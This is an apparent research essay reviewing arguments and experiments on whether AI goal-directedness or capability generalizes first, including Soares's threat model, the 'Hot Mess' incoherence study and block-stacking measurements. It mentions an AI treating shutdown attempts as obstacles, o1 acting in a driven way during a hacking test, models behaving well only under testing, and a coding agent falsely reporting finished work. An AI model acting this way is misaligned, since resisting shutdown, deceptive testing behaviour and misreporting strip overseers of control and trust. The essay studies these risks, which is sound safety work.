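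This assumption is easy to miss because the debate uses "capability" broadly. In *Refining the Sharp Left Turn Threat Model, Part 1*, Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022) break the argument into three claims: capabilities will generalize to many domains, existing alignment methods will fail when they do, and people won't be able to step in. They mention "doing things for reasons" when discussing what the core of general intelligence might be. If that is the core, goal-directedness is part of what spreads when capabilities generalize.

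In Bushnaq's argument about self-correction, competence depends on goal-directedness. The model in the example fixes its logarithm because it is trying to design a bridge that stands up. The original model in Ritchie and colleagues' office tasks noticed its impossible rates but did not correct them. If an agent has to be trying to achieve something before it repairs its own skills, goal-directedness can't lag far behind capability in a new domain, at least where the agent has to work things out for itself. Goal-directedness could still appear well before capability.

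The view therefore predicts that few highly capable AIs will be passive outside their training domain. An agent that could run the whole conference but stops after one email should become rare as capabilities generalize. Finding that such agents are common would weaken Soares's threat model, even if he were right that the intended goal fails to generalize.

The view doesn't predict whether goal-directedness generalizes faster than capability. If the software agent skilfully fills the conference hall with the wrong people, that fits Soares's prediction whether training on software raised its persistence at event planning by 2 points or by 20, and whether its persistence rose before or after its skill. People tried to fly for centuries before anyone managed it, which might suggest that trying comes first. But they already had general intelligence, and they failed for lack of knowledge that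 no other field could fully supply.

Evidence for Millidge's side wouldn't settle whether goal-directedness generalizes faster than capability either, because an agent could know exactly what makes a good conference, want the user to have one, and still give up when the first hotel turns it down.

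## The views that the two arrive together, or that goal-directedness stays local

An agent that gives up when the first hotel turns it down can't run a conference, however much it knows about conferences. Soares generalized this point in *Ability to Solve Long-Horizon Tasks Correlates With Wanting Things* (2023). If the argument is right, goal-directedness and capability can't differ much on long tasks, so it makes little sense to ask which reaches a new domain first. Others reject the question because they doubt that goal-directedness generalizes much at all. They think a trained agent has many separate habits that particular situations trigger, and running a conference may never trigger the ones it learned from software work.

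### Wanting as getting past obstacles

Soares counts a system as wanting an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings about that outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles, whether or not it feels anything. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start talking about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

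Long tasks call for this behaviour because nobody can foresee everything that will go wrong. Over six months of planning, the conference agent might lose its venue, its keynote speaker and a third of its budget. If each setback changed its target, it would rarely reach the original one. Soares therefore expects AIs to act more as if they want things as they get better at long tasks, and thinks that getting better without this change would be close to a contradiction. Wanting comes in degrees, and a chess program already has some, since it steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays.

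In a later review of the post, Byrnes calls this a duality. Some people are relieved that language models don't seem to try hard at long-term goals, while investors are disappointed that the same models can't found and run a company. Both groups are reacting to the same limitation, so anyone who builds a model that can run a company also brings back the safety problem.

Some tasks require more goal-directedness than others. In *How Could a Machine End Up With Its Own Priorities?*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that an AI might cure Alzheimer's disease through good intuitions about drugs, without much persistence. They think curing ageing would take far more persistence, because the AI would have to work out a great deal of biochemistry for itself.

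Soares admits that the argument is almost a tautology, which limits what it shows about transfer. The argument concerns what a system achieves on its own, not what it could achieve if it fully tried. Suppose the agent stops after every step, and the user keeps typing "carry on" until the conference has taken place. Soares could rightly say that the agent would have failed without the user's persistence, but its capability still generalized to event planning before its goal-directedness did.

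Getting past obstacles is partly a skill, though, and training that improved this skill could raise persistence and competence together in many domains. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* offers preliminary support. It treats persistence, dexterity and adaptability as abilities that long tasks depend on, and reports that scores on a simple adaptability test correlated at *r* = 0.95 with those on the software benchmark SWE-bench. But more capable models tend to score higher on most tests, so the correlation doesn't show that training a model in one domain raises persistence and competence together in another.

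Yudkowsky and Soares also cite OpenAI's o1, which behaved in a driven way during a computer-security test even though OpenAI had trained it to solve puzzles in general, not to hack. That looks like transfer, but the example has a selection problem, because the incident would probably never have become famous if o1 had tried hard and failed, or had known what to do and stopped early.

### Who chooses the target

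Soares's post ends with people trying to shut an AI down and becoming one more obstacle for it to remove. Some commenters replied that this requires a stronger kind of wanting than Soares argued for. Language-model agents already look for ways around obstacles when prompted to achieve something. If an agent pursues a new goal just as readily when the user changes the prompt, people control what it wants. Such an agent might complete a six-month project without having a goal of its own that would make it resist shutdown.

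One commenter compared these agents to a short-sighted employee whose manager keeps redirecting them. The manager can be a scaffold that prompts the model to plan, criticize the plan, act and repeat. Training might even keep the model short-sighted. If people rated each hour of work by how useful it looked, the model might come to aim for good hourly ratings instead of a finished project.

A defender of the post quoted an older reply in which Soares argued that a full plan for a messy project would need a branch for every possible surprise and would soon grow too large to write down, so something has to keep reasoning as events unfold. Critics saw no reason why a user couldn't ask the model for the best next action each time. Another defender answered that an agent that wants whatever its prompt specifies still wants something, and that whether people can see and control what it wants is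 a separate question. Both sides accepted that heavy use of RL could take that control away.

An agent that works as hard as it can at whatever its prompt requests is fully goal-directed by Everitt and colleagues' definition, so the defenders seem right about the term. The critics, who doubt that the agent carries a goal of its own from one prompt to the next, seem right about the risk, but their doubt is about goal content.

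The scaffold complicates the question of transfer. If the planning and retrying come from ordinary software, they will appear in any domain where a developer attaches that software, without any training. Attaching it for conference planning, for example, would immediately make the whole system more persistent at that task without changing the model inside it.

### Habits that need a trigger

Another commenter predicted that AIs would manage long tasks, such as writing a book with plenty of foreshadowing, without "general, cross-situational goal-directedness". The commenter gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI novels would win at least half of blind comparisons with novels picked at random from a bookstore, and an 85% chance that, if they did, an AI about as tool-like as GPT-4 could write them. A third participant objected that the second forecast would be very hard to judge because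 nobody could yet say what makes something a tool rather than an agent.

Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "Messy" Goal-Directedness*, describes what might explain the difference. A mind with clean goal-directedness has a slot that holds a goal and an engine that pursues it. The engine includes a model of the world and an ability to work out which actions lead to which outcomes. If the goal in the slot changes, the same engine pursues the new one. The tic-tac-toe program that plays well as soon as it gets new rules comes close to this.

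In a mind with messy goal-directedness, the pursuit of goals emerges from a mix of impulses, desires and rules of thumb that each become active in certain situations. Its goals are not clearly separate from its beliefs and skills. Carlsmith relates messiness to being "sphex-ish", after a digger wasp known for repeating a routine that no longer makes sense. Sphex-ish behaviour looks purposeful in familiar situations but stops serving its purpose when the situation changes slightly.

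If the software agent is clean, training improves a general ability to pursue goals, which the user can also apply to planning a conference. Everything the agent has learned about persistence should apply there too. If the agent is messy, its persistence may consist of habits such as rerunning the tests, which planning a conference would not trigger.

Carlsmith places humans somewhere between habit and explicit reasoning, and doesn't claim that AIs act only from habit. People can often do a decent job of an unfamiliar task on the first try, but they also take a cookie because they walked past the jar. The mix depends partly on the tasks a mind faces. A trader with the right instincts about bonds may beat one who reasons through every trade, though the same instincts would work badly for cryptocurrency. Explicit reasoning is more useful when tasks vary, because it can adjust to new obstacles.

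The view that goal-directedness stays local is most plausible for agents with narrow training, and developers have strong reasons to train agents on a wide range of tasks. But wide training doesn't guarantee that an agent will develop a single, general mechanism for pursuing goals. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent tends to find whatever mechanism most easily produces useful behaviour. They give the example of squirrels, which evolved instincts because those were much easier for evolution to find than the ability to plan a whole life around passing on genes.

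Messiness may also undermine the distinction between goal-directedness and capability. Carlsmith imagines two equally intelligent and fit people applying for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the job so he can donate his wages to animal-welfare causes, while Fred enjoys doing the work efficiently. Bob would probably do the job worse, even if he tried his best, because his horror would distract him and he would handle the animals more gently. His compassion affects both what he wants and how well he works. If trained agents are like this, researchers may find no part of them that is only skill or only motivation, and the question of which spread first may have no exact answer.

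### The Hot Mess study

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for mess in what models do. They wanted to know whether models fail because they consistently pursue the wrong thing or because they don't consistently pursue anything. To find out, they gave each model the same question or task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

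Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is how widely its individual results scatter around that average. The paper defines incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

Incoherence = Variance / Error

Suppose two coding agents each try ten times to fix a bug, and a single test scores each attempt 1 or 0.

| | Attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
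|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| Agent B | 8 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |

Agent A's average score is 0.2, which is 0.8 short of a pass, so its squared bias is 0.64. The two agents have the same variance, but B has so little bias that variance makes up most of its error. B is therefore both the better agent and the more incoherent one. With a single pass-or-fail test, incoherence always equals the pass rate. With many tests, Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance by the total error, so an agent that always passes some tests and always fails the others has zero incoherence.

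The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models, all from 2025. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 software problems from SWE-bench, and questions about how a model would react to situations such as being disconnected. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities. Other versions gave similar results.

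#### Longer reasoning and harder tasks

Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long models reasoned about them, and found that incoherence rose with reasoning length across all the models and kinds of task they measured. On software tasks, it rose with the number of actions. Models also tended to be wrong more often on the questions they reasoned about for longer, so length was partly a proxy for difficulty.

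To separate length from difficulty, they split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were much more incoherent.

They also raised the models' reasoning budgets, which let the models think for longer. This improved accuracy and slightly *reduced* incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers to the same question also reduced incoherence, but an agent acting in the world usually can't do this, because actions such as paying a deposit can't be repeated and averaged.

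#### Larger models

Model size had no consistent effect on how incoherent errors were. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, they were about as incoherent or more so, though the trend was noisy. Larger models had less bias at every difficulty level, but on the hardest questions variance fell more slowly than bias as size increased, so it made up a larger share of the remaining error.

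The paper also includes a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

The most relevant experiment used much smaller networks, with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters. Hägele and colleagues trained them to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, to test whether a network becomes an optimizer before it settles on the right objective. Each network trained on thousands of the optimizer's paths and then had to take 2,048 steps by itself from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks had less error from both bias and variance, but bias fell much faster with size. The researchers conclude that the networks learn the correct objective before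 they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

Hägele and colleagues take this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their summary gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

They also support this by arguing that only a vanishingly small fraction of the systems that could produce a sequence of actions pursue a fixed objective, so developers have to work hard to get one. Such systems are rare, but so are systems that write grammatical English, and language models do that very well. Training doesn't pick systems at random, so their rarity is little indication of how hard it is to produce one that pursues a fixed objective.

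### Does the measure capture incoherence?

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" Paper Overstates Its Case*, RobertM (2026) objects that the "Hot Mess" paper's measure of incoherence doesn't match the ordinary meaning of the word. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfect, yet nearly all of its error counts as incoherent. The measure also rates a broken model that gives the same answer to every question as perfectly coherent. RobertM sees no reason to conclude that a powerful AI with a high incoherence score would be unable to pursue goals against people's interests.

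One author accepted that the term had caused confusion and said the study measured something closer to whether errors are consistent across attempts. The revised version calls it "error-incoherence". Another author still thought a high score would be good news, because any wrong goals a model pursued would vary between runs. That would be reassuring about the errors only if the tests had revealed the model's goals. A model that behaved well during testing and pursued something else afterwards could score well on both bias and variance.

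RobertM also points out that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. The paper also tested the Gemma3 family, which became less incoherent with size on four of five groups of general-knowledge questions. The author who defended the measure replied that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in the survey and in the optimizer experiment. Those two are the weakest evidence about how language models behave, because the survey records people's impressions and the optimizer experiment uses tiny networks. The safest reading is that the effect of size depends on the experiment, a more modest claim that also appears in the paper's abstract.

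The more serious problem for this question is that bias can come from inability. Small networks in the optimizer experiment missed the lowest point because they couldn't keep to the path, as RobertM notes, and nothing suggests that they were aiming somewhere else. Likewise, a conference agent that misreads the contract could book the same wrong week in all 30 attempts, whatever its goal. Also, the networks in the optimizer experiment always chose their most likely next step, so their variance came from different starting points, whereas the language models' variance came from repeated attempts at the same question.

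#### Length and difficulty

Another critic accepts that incoherence rises with the length of reasoning but doubts that this reveals anything about the models. On many questions, a short chain of plausible reasoning can support only one or two of the answers, while a longer chain can support almost any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers for any reasoner. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out, because the question itself determines which answers short and long chains can support.

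Models might also reason for longer because they have already become confused. I doubt that length itself causes incoherence, because incoherence mostly fell in the reasoning-budget experiment, the only one in which the researchers deliberately gave language models more room to think.

#### Different failures in one number

A third critic argues that the measure combines failures with different causes. An agent may read that the conference budget is £40,000, lose track of this over hundreds of steps and overspend. It may overspend because it never asked what the budget was, though it could have found out with one question. Or it may know the budget, remember it throughout and overspend anyway.

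The critic proposes two tests to tell the causes of these failures apart. If repeating the budget just before the decision fixes the problem, the agent had lost track of it. If an explicit chance to ask for more information fixes the problem, the agent hadn't thought to look. Failures that survive both tests point to a fault in what the agent values. The critic expects lost information to explain most of the incoherence in long tasks, but reports no results from either test.

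These distinctions matter more for goal-directedness than the overall score does. Losing track of the budget may be a failure of capability, caused by limited memory. An agent that could have asked but didn't falls short in goal-directedness. An agent that knowingly overspends may be pursuing a different goal with great determination.

### What the study can say about transfer

Hägele and colleagues compared finished language models' errors on different tasks, but didn't measure how training on one kind of task changed behaviour on the rest. They also trained their own networks, but tested them on the same mathematical function they had used in training. Their results therefore can't give a transfer share or show whether goal-directedness or capability reaches a new domain first.

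The optimizer experiment comes closest to testing this, and it mildly favours Millidge's side of the debate about goals, since networks got the objective right at smaller sizes than they needed to pursue it reliably. But every training example pointed towards the correct objective, whereas Soares worries about cases in which training fits several goals equally well. The result also concerns network size, not the order in which these abilities develop during training.

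The study only weakly supports the view that goal-directedness stays local. A model that answers inconsistently might be acting on a mix of habits, but habits can also produce very regular behaviour. The digger wasp, for example, makes the same mistake every time. An agent driven by habits could therefore have low incoherence, and an agent pursuing a single goal could have high incoherence if it made occasional slips.

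A transfer experiment could still borrow the method by giving the software agent the same event-planning task 30 times before its software training and 30 times after, with requirements that a program can check, such as 200 seats on the right dates. If goal-directedness and capability arrive together, the trained agent should recover from more setbacks in event planning and also handle each step better. If goal-directedness stays local, the agent should recover from more setbacks in software but not in event planning. Researchers would have to record recoveries separately, because incoherence doesn't measure them. An agent that sends one email and stops in all 30 attempts has an incoherence score of zero, while an agent that works hard on the event but misses a different requirement each time scores much higher.

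## Whether goal-directedness can be measured apart from capability

Success rates can't show whether goal-directedness or capability has spread to a new domain. Suppose software training raises an agent's success rate at organizing small events from 20% to 35%. The agent may have become more capable, for example by learning to read contracts, or more goal-directed, for example by trying a second hotel after the first one turned it down. Splitting its errors into bias and variance wouldn't distinguish these explanations, since either change could affect both bias and variance.

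Failures are ambiguous in the same way. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a user gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 80 files to check and fix. The agent reported finishing all 80 but had opened only 11. It could presumably have opened the other 69, so the episode is little evidence of how well it can fix a file. Nolan also describes an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions by Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, who concluded in April 2026 that the tool had become "lazy". Anthropic partly attributed the change to an attempt to make the model more concise. A benchmark that counted only finished work could have recorded the change as a loss of capability.

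Everitt and colleagues criticize AI safety researchers for often treating goal-directedness as the propensity to achieve a goal. Under that definition, an agent that learns to read contracts necessarily becomes more goal-directed, so nobody could find out whether goal-directedness or capability spread first.

### Scoring an agent against its own ceiling

Their alternative compares what the agent achieves with what it could achieve:

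*GD* = (*R*<sub>agent</sub> − *R*<sub>random</sub>) / (*R*<sub>full</sub> − *R*<sub>random</sub>)

*R*<sub>agent</sub> is the agent's average return, where return is the total reward collected on the task. *R*<sub>random</sub> is the average return from choosing actions at random. *R*<sub>full</sub> is the best average return achievable with the agent's capabilities. An agent that does as well as its capabilities allow scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated the agent's capabilities.

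The hard part is finding *R*<sub>full</sub>, which Everitt and colleagues estimate from subtasks. In their simplest task, the agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the agent can measure each one as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10%. The relevant capability is estimating heights, so the researchers test that separately, asking only for the height of one block and recording the agent's error. A simulation then works out what the agent would achieve if it used this skill fully:

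1. Take a set of blocks from the main task, with their true heights.
2. Add to each height an error drawn from those the agent made in the separate test.
3. Pick the two blocks that now look tallest.
4. Record their true combined height.

The average over 10,000 rounds is *R*<sub>full</sub>. Picking two blocks at random in each round gives *R*<sub>random</sub>.

Here is an illustrative example with invented results. Two random blocks average 15 cm. With five blocks to choose from, an agent with perfect estimates would average 17.5 cm, but the software agent's estimates are slightly off, so full use of its skill would give 17.2 cm. It actually gets 16.1 cm:

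(16.1 − 15) / (17.2 − 15) = 1.1 / 2.2 = 0.5

The agent then trains on software and takes both tests again. The table shows three possible results.

| | Full use | Actual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before software training | 17.2 cm | 16.1 cm | 0.50 |
| After, case A | 17.2 cm | 16.8 cm | 0.82 |
| After, case B | 17.4 cm | 16.2 cm | 0.50 |
| After, case C | 17.4 cm | 16.1 cm | 0.46 |

In case A, goal-directedness transferred but capability did not. The agent estimates heights no better than before when that is its only task, but it now uses more of its skill when building. In case B, only capability transferred.

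In Case C, the agent builds exactly the same towers as before training, yet its goal-directedness score falls because it has gained skill that it doesn't use. This follows from the definition, but it means that a change in capability alone can also look like a change in goal-directedness. A transfer study should therefore report the ceiling and the actual result beside the score.

### The block-stacking experiments

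Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Each model attempted four composite tasks with three, four or five blocks, doing 30 randomized runs per setting. The first task was the two-block tower. In the second, the agent knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In the third, the agent also had to build the towers, with a 20% chance that a random action would replace its own and a 20% chance that a Wikipedia excerpt would interrupt the environment's reply. The fourth combined everything, so the agent also had to measure the blocks first.

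Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some of these tasks. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers. The researchers checked whether the longer text that models had to keep track of explained the drop, and found that it didn't.

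The scores also measured goal-directedness separately from success. In the third task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes but still scored very high, because they built just as well during the full task as when they only had to build. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they built almost perfectly on its own but did no better than the other models at the full task.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. With a few exceptions among the Gemini models, the order was also similar on two simpler tests of persistence, which measured how much of a fallen tower a model rebuilt and how many measurements it took before giving a height. Everitt and colleagues suggest that goal-directedness is to some extent a property of the model rather than of the task.

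All of these tests used the same blocks world, with the same observations and nearly the same actions, so they cover only one domain. A model that persists in measuring blocks might still give up on a task in another domain, such as booking a hotel. Everitt and colleagues want tests on hundreds of tasks across tens of domains before anyone treats goal-directedness as a robust property. A stable ranking of models also wouldn't show that goal-directedness learned in one domain transfers to others, because the researchers tested finished models and didn't train any.

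They also varied the prompt for one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on the two-block task. Telling it to "really go for it" raised its performance, and telling it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother" lowered it, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed far below its ceiling. If encouragement had closed the gap, the cause would almost certainly have been disposition. Since it didn't, some of the gap could be due to a missing skill.

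Everitt and colleagues tested models that are now old, and their results exclude models that reason at length before acting, the kind that matters most today. They tried such models, but these often invented the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult. They also dropped runs in which a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. Such runs were rare except among the smaller models, but they may be the ones in which an agent stopped pursuing its goal.

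*GDM paper*, a comment on the LessWrong forum, raises another problem, which is that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet already scored above 95%, and GPT-4 above 70%. The tests therefore can't show whether later models are more goal-directed. They would also be poor tests of transfer, because an agent that starts at 95% can gain at most 5 percentage points, however much training has changed it. A transfer study needs tasks on which the agent's goal-directedness starts well below the maximum.

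### What the subtasks can miss

Everitt and colleagues' measure depends on an accurate estimate of how well an agent would perform if it fully used its capabilities. Combining skills may itself be a skill, and the subtasks don't test it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, reports that agents often get most individual steps right and still fail the whole task. For instance, accuracy at calling single tools doesn't predict success when a task needs many calls that depend on one another. An agent that can't combine its skills would look unmotivated on this measure.

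They answer that, judging by the models' logs, the models nearly always had the right idea about how to approach the block tasks, although some needed a nudge to realize that their first arrangement might not be the best. This answer is convincing for a task with five blocks but less so for planning a conference, where much of the job is knowing when to stop negotiating with one venue and approach another.

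A second weakness makes scores too high. The method assumes that an agent tries harder on a small subtask than on the full task. An agent trained to keep everything short might take only one measurement in both. Its subtask estimates would then be poor, so the simulation would underestimate how well it could do on the full task, and the agent would score close to 1. Everitt and colleagues did find large gaps between subtasks and full tasks, so the assumption can't be badly wrong for most of their models. But software training could make an agent more diligent on subtasks too, and the method would then count part of the gain in goal-directedness as a gain in capability.

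Many tasks also don't divide as neatly as block-stacking does. Researchers could test the conference agent separately on comparing venues, reading contracts and writing to speakers, but they would have no simple rule for predicting from those results how good a conference it could run, because so much depends on what the hotels and speakers do.

### Using tasks the agent can already do

Another approach avoids estimating a ceiling by choosing tasks the agent has already shown it can do. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compares how six current models work as teammates at two settings of reasoning effort, using tasks that each model solves alone at both settings. Higher effort raised the models' scores for taking the initiative by 8.4 points on average.

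Kimi K3.1 Pro, by contrast, passed fewer runs at high effort (27%) than at the default setting (52%) on 28 initiative tasks that it could solve alone at either setting. It wrote 26% more text at high effort but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89. The model evidently had the technical skill for these tasks, so the drop looks like a change in disposition, with more deliberation and less action. But working with a teammate requires judgement that working alone doesn't, such as recognizing when to go ahead without asking, and high effort may have affected that judgement.

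*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* also uses deliberately easy questions, so that answers reflect what a model tends to do. Its formal model allows for a tendency that can be too strong as well as too weak:

*P*(success) ∝ σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*<sub>lower</sub>)) × σ(*a*(*b*<sub>upper</sub> − *θ*))

*θ* is the strength of the tendency, σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, *a* sets how steep the curve is, and the two values of *b* are the ends of the range of *θ* that a question allows. Suppose a model with a tendency to choose red must pick between a red pot containing $100 and a blue pot containing more. Even a slight tendency leads to the wrong choice if the blue pot contains $101, but only a strong one does if it contains $200.

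It seems that an agent can have too little persistence or too much. Everitt and colleagues' score would be low in both cases, because an agent that gives up too soon and one that retries too often both achieve less than they could. The score therefore couldn't be used to tell whether software training had made an agent too timid or too stubborn. The propensity method might distinguish the two, but so far nobody has applied it to goal-directedness. The propensity paper covers four tendencies and finds that estimates from one benchmark predict behaviour on other tasks. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* extends the list to 28, of which conscientiousness and the need for achievement are the closest to goal-directedness. Its release includes questions and scoring guides but no scores for any AI system.

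In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) covered a much wider range of tasks than block-stacking, including programming, summarizing and creative writing. They asked five models to rate their motivation for each task from 0 to 100, then had a language model judge the work. Higher ratings correlated with more effort (0.31 to 0.44) and better performance (0.33 to 0.41). Task type accounted for 68% of the variation in the ratings, which were high for coding and low for repetitive work. If effort follows these ratings, an agent could be much more goal-directed in software than elsewhere.

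But the ratings may partly reflect ability. Nahum and colleagues found that the models' answers about motivation fell into two groups, roughly "want" and "able", which correlated at 0.66. A model might report more motivation for coding because it codes well. Without an estimate of what each model could do at full effort, the correlations can't separate motivation from ability.

The prompts in the same study provide cleaner evidence, because changing a prompt doesn't change the model's training. Telling models that a task was meaningless or futile reliably reduced their effort and the quality of their work. Encouragement, including the promise of a $1,000 reward, helped some models but not others. These findings resemble the result with blocks and extend it to ordinary tasks, though most of the five models are as old as those Everitt and colleagues tested.

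### Knowing and doing

Some researchers look for cases where an agent works out what to do and then doesn't do it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) uses a bandit task, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. A standard formula scores each option by its average reward so far, plus a bonus if the agent has rarely tried it. A model "knows" if it calculates the scores correctly in its written reasoning, and "does" if it then picks the highest-scoring option.

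*PaperGuide* (2026) applies a test of this kind outside a model's training domain, where studies rarely measure both goal-directedness and capability. It compared a small model trained to read research papers with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model of the same size, on a three-option bandit game.

| | General-purpose model | Paper-reading model |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned correctly | 13.7% | 16.5% |
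| Acted on correct reasoning | 41.6% | 50.3% |

Which of these improved more depends on the scale. As ratios, both rose by about a fifth. But a model picking at random would choose the best of three options a third of the time. On the scale Everitt and colleagues suggest, where random choice is 0 and perfect follow-through is 1, the score for acting on correct reasoning roughly doubled, from 0.12 to 0.25. This would suggest that the disposition carried over more than the competence, but one small model playing one game is far too little evidence to establish it. Copying the right answer from a page of arithmetic also takes some skill for a model that gets the arithmetic right only a sixth of the time, so the follow-through score partly reflects capability.

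*STOCKTAKE* (2026) points out that an agent's ignorance can easily be mistaken for a failure to act. For example, if the keynote speaker drops out and nobody tells the agent planning the conference, its work shouldn't be compared with that of a planner who knew. *STOCKTAKE* therefore compares agents with an ideal reasoner that sees only what they see. An agent scores 0 if it does no better than a policy that ignores the evidence, and 1 if it matches the ideal reasoner. An agent can still score below 1 because it draws worse conclusions from the same evidence, which is a lack of capability. The benchmark therefore separately measures how long an agent takes to detect a change and how often it acts on what it has detected. The second measure comes closer to goal-directedness.

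### Reading the agent's map

All these methods infer beliefs from what an agent writes or does. Arghal and colleagues also looked inside the model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells with walls, and compared each move with the best available one.

The model made more wrong moves as the grids got larger and more crowded. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout. It also fetched a key whenever it needed one to open a door. But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still picked the key up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. They suspect the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress.

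To find out how the model represented its surroundings, the researchers trained probes, small networks that predict the contents of each cell from the model's internal activity. The best probes were right about 70% of the time, and the resulting map was imprecise but usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if this map had been accurate. An agent that makes such moves may be fully goal-directed but poorly informed.

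Chance could explain some of that figure. On an open grid, any given move would fit a map with a randomly placed goal almost half the time. The result is most convincing on grids with few walls, where the map accounted for 88.4% of wrong moves, and least convincing in mazes, where it accounted for 37.4%. The model also may not have used the decoded map. Preliminary attempts to change its behaviour by editing its internal activity worked only when the researchers edited every layer at once.

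Some of the same researchers went further in October 2026. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied the same model on a 9 by 9 grid and split the value it lost with each move into two parts:

Total loss = belief–action gap + value of perfect information

An agent that is fairly sure the goal is to its left, but goes right, has a large belief–action gap. If it goes left, it may still lose something because it was uncertain, and the second term measures that loss. The researchers used probes to estimate the model's beliefs and inferred from its moves how it valued each position. They did this both before the model reasoned, by forcing it to move immediately, and after it reasoned.

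| Average over 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |

Reasoning made the model's moves match its beliefs more closely, even though the beliefs that the probes could read became vaguer. If the gap between belief and action reflects goal-directedness and the clarity of those beliefs reflects capability, then goal-directedness rose while capability fell within a single decision. The success rate alone would have shown only a modest improvement.

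The size of the change is doubtful, though. Okcu and colleagues fitted one set of values to the moves before reasoning and another to the moves after it. The first set predicted 29.2% of moves in new positions, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four directions, and the second predicted 45.2%. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from using a more predictive set of values after reasoning. The method is also somewhat circular, because it infers an agent's values from its moves and then judges the moves by those values. But it doesn't assume the agent wants what its prompt requested, so it could in principle detect an agent strongly directed towards a goal of its own.

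### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

All of these measurements require someone to decide what counts as the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that this makes objective measurement impossible. In their view, a goal-directedness score describes how well an observer's model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

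Their main argument is that a goal-directedness score could depend on how finely the goal is described. A mouse that runs towards a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it may want it now or later. In the conference case, an agent that fills the hall with anyone willing to register would score well if the goal is a full hall and badly if the goal is a useful event. Measurement is harder still when other agents are involved. A mouse that turns away from the cheese may be bluffing a rival or may have a poor sense of smell, and modelling what each mouse thinks about the other quickly becomes too complex to compute.

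One group of researchers argues that looking inside a system doesn't help measure its goal-directedness, because different systems can implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but a classifier trained to identify the task from a network's weights did no better than chance.

That experiment is weak evidence about language models because the classifier used raw weights, whereas Arghal and colleagues examined a single model's activity as it worked on a task. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) provides more direct evidence against the claim that a goal cannot be located inside a model. It identifies certain components of language models, called attention heads, that repeatedly reread the task during coding. When the researchers made these heads read a stored representation of a different task, the model switched to the corresponding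 part of that task in about 79% of cases. Rajcic and Søgaard could reply that the heads retrieve the goal from the prompt, which partly supports their point that a goal need not lie wholly inside the agent. But the result does show that the goal in the prompt has a traceable effect on the model's behavior, regardless of who observes it.

The argument about description is harder to dismiss. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) give the best reply in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They accept that any measurement of agency depends on a frame of reference, which specifies the boundary between the agent and its environment, what counts as the source of an action, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Without such choices, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° counts as having that goal and achieving it perfectly. But some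 frames may be better than others, and Abel and colleagues suggest choosing between them by how well they predict or explain behaviour, though they leave the details to future work.

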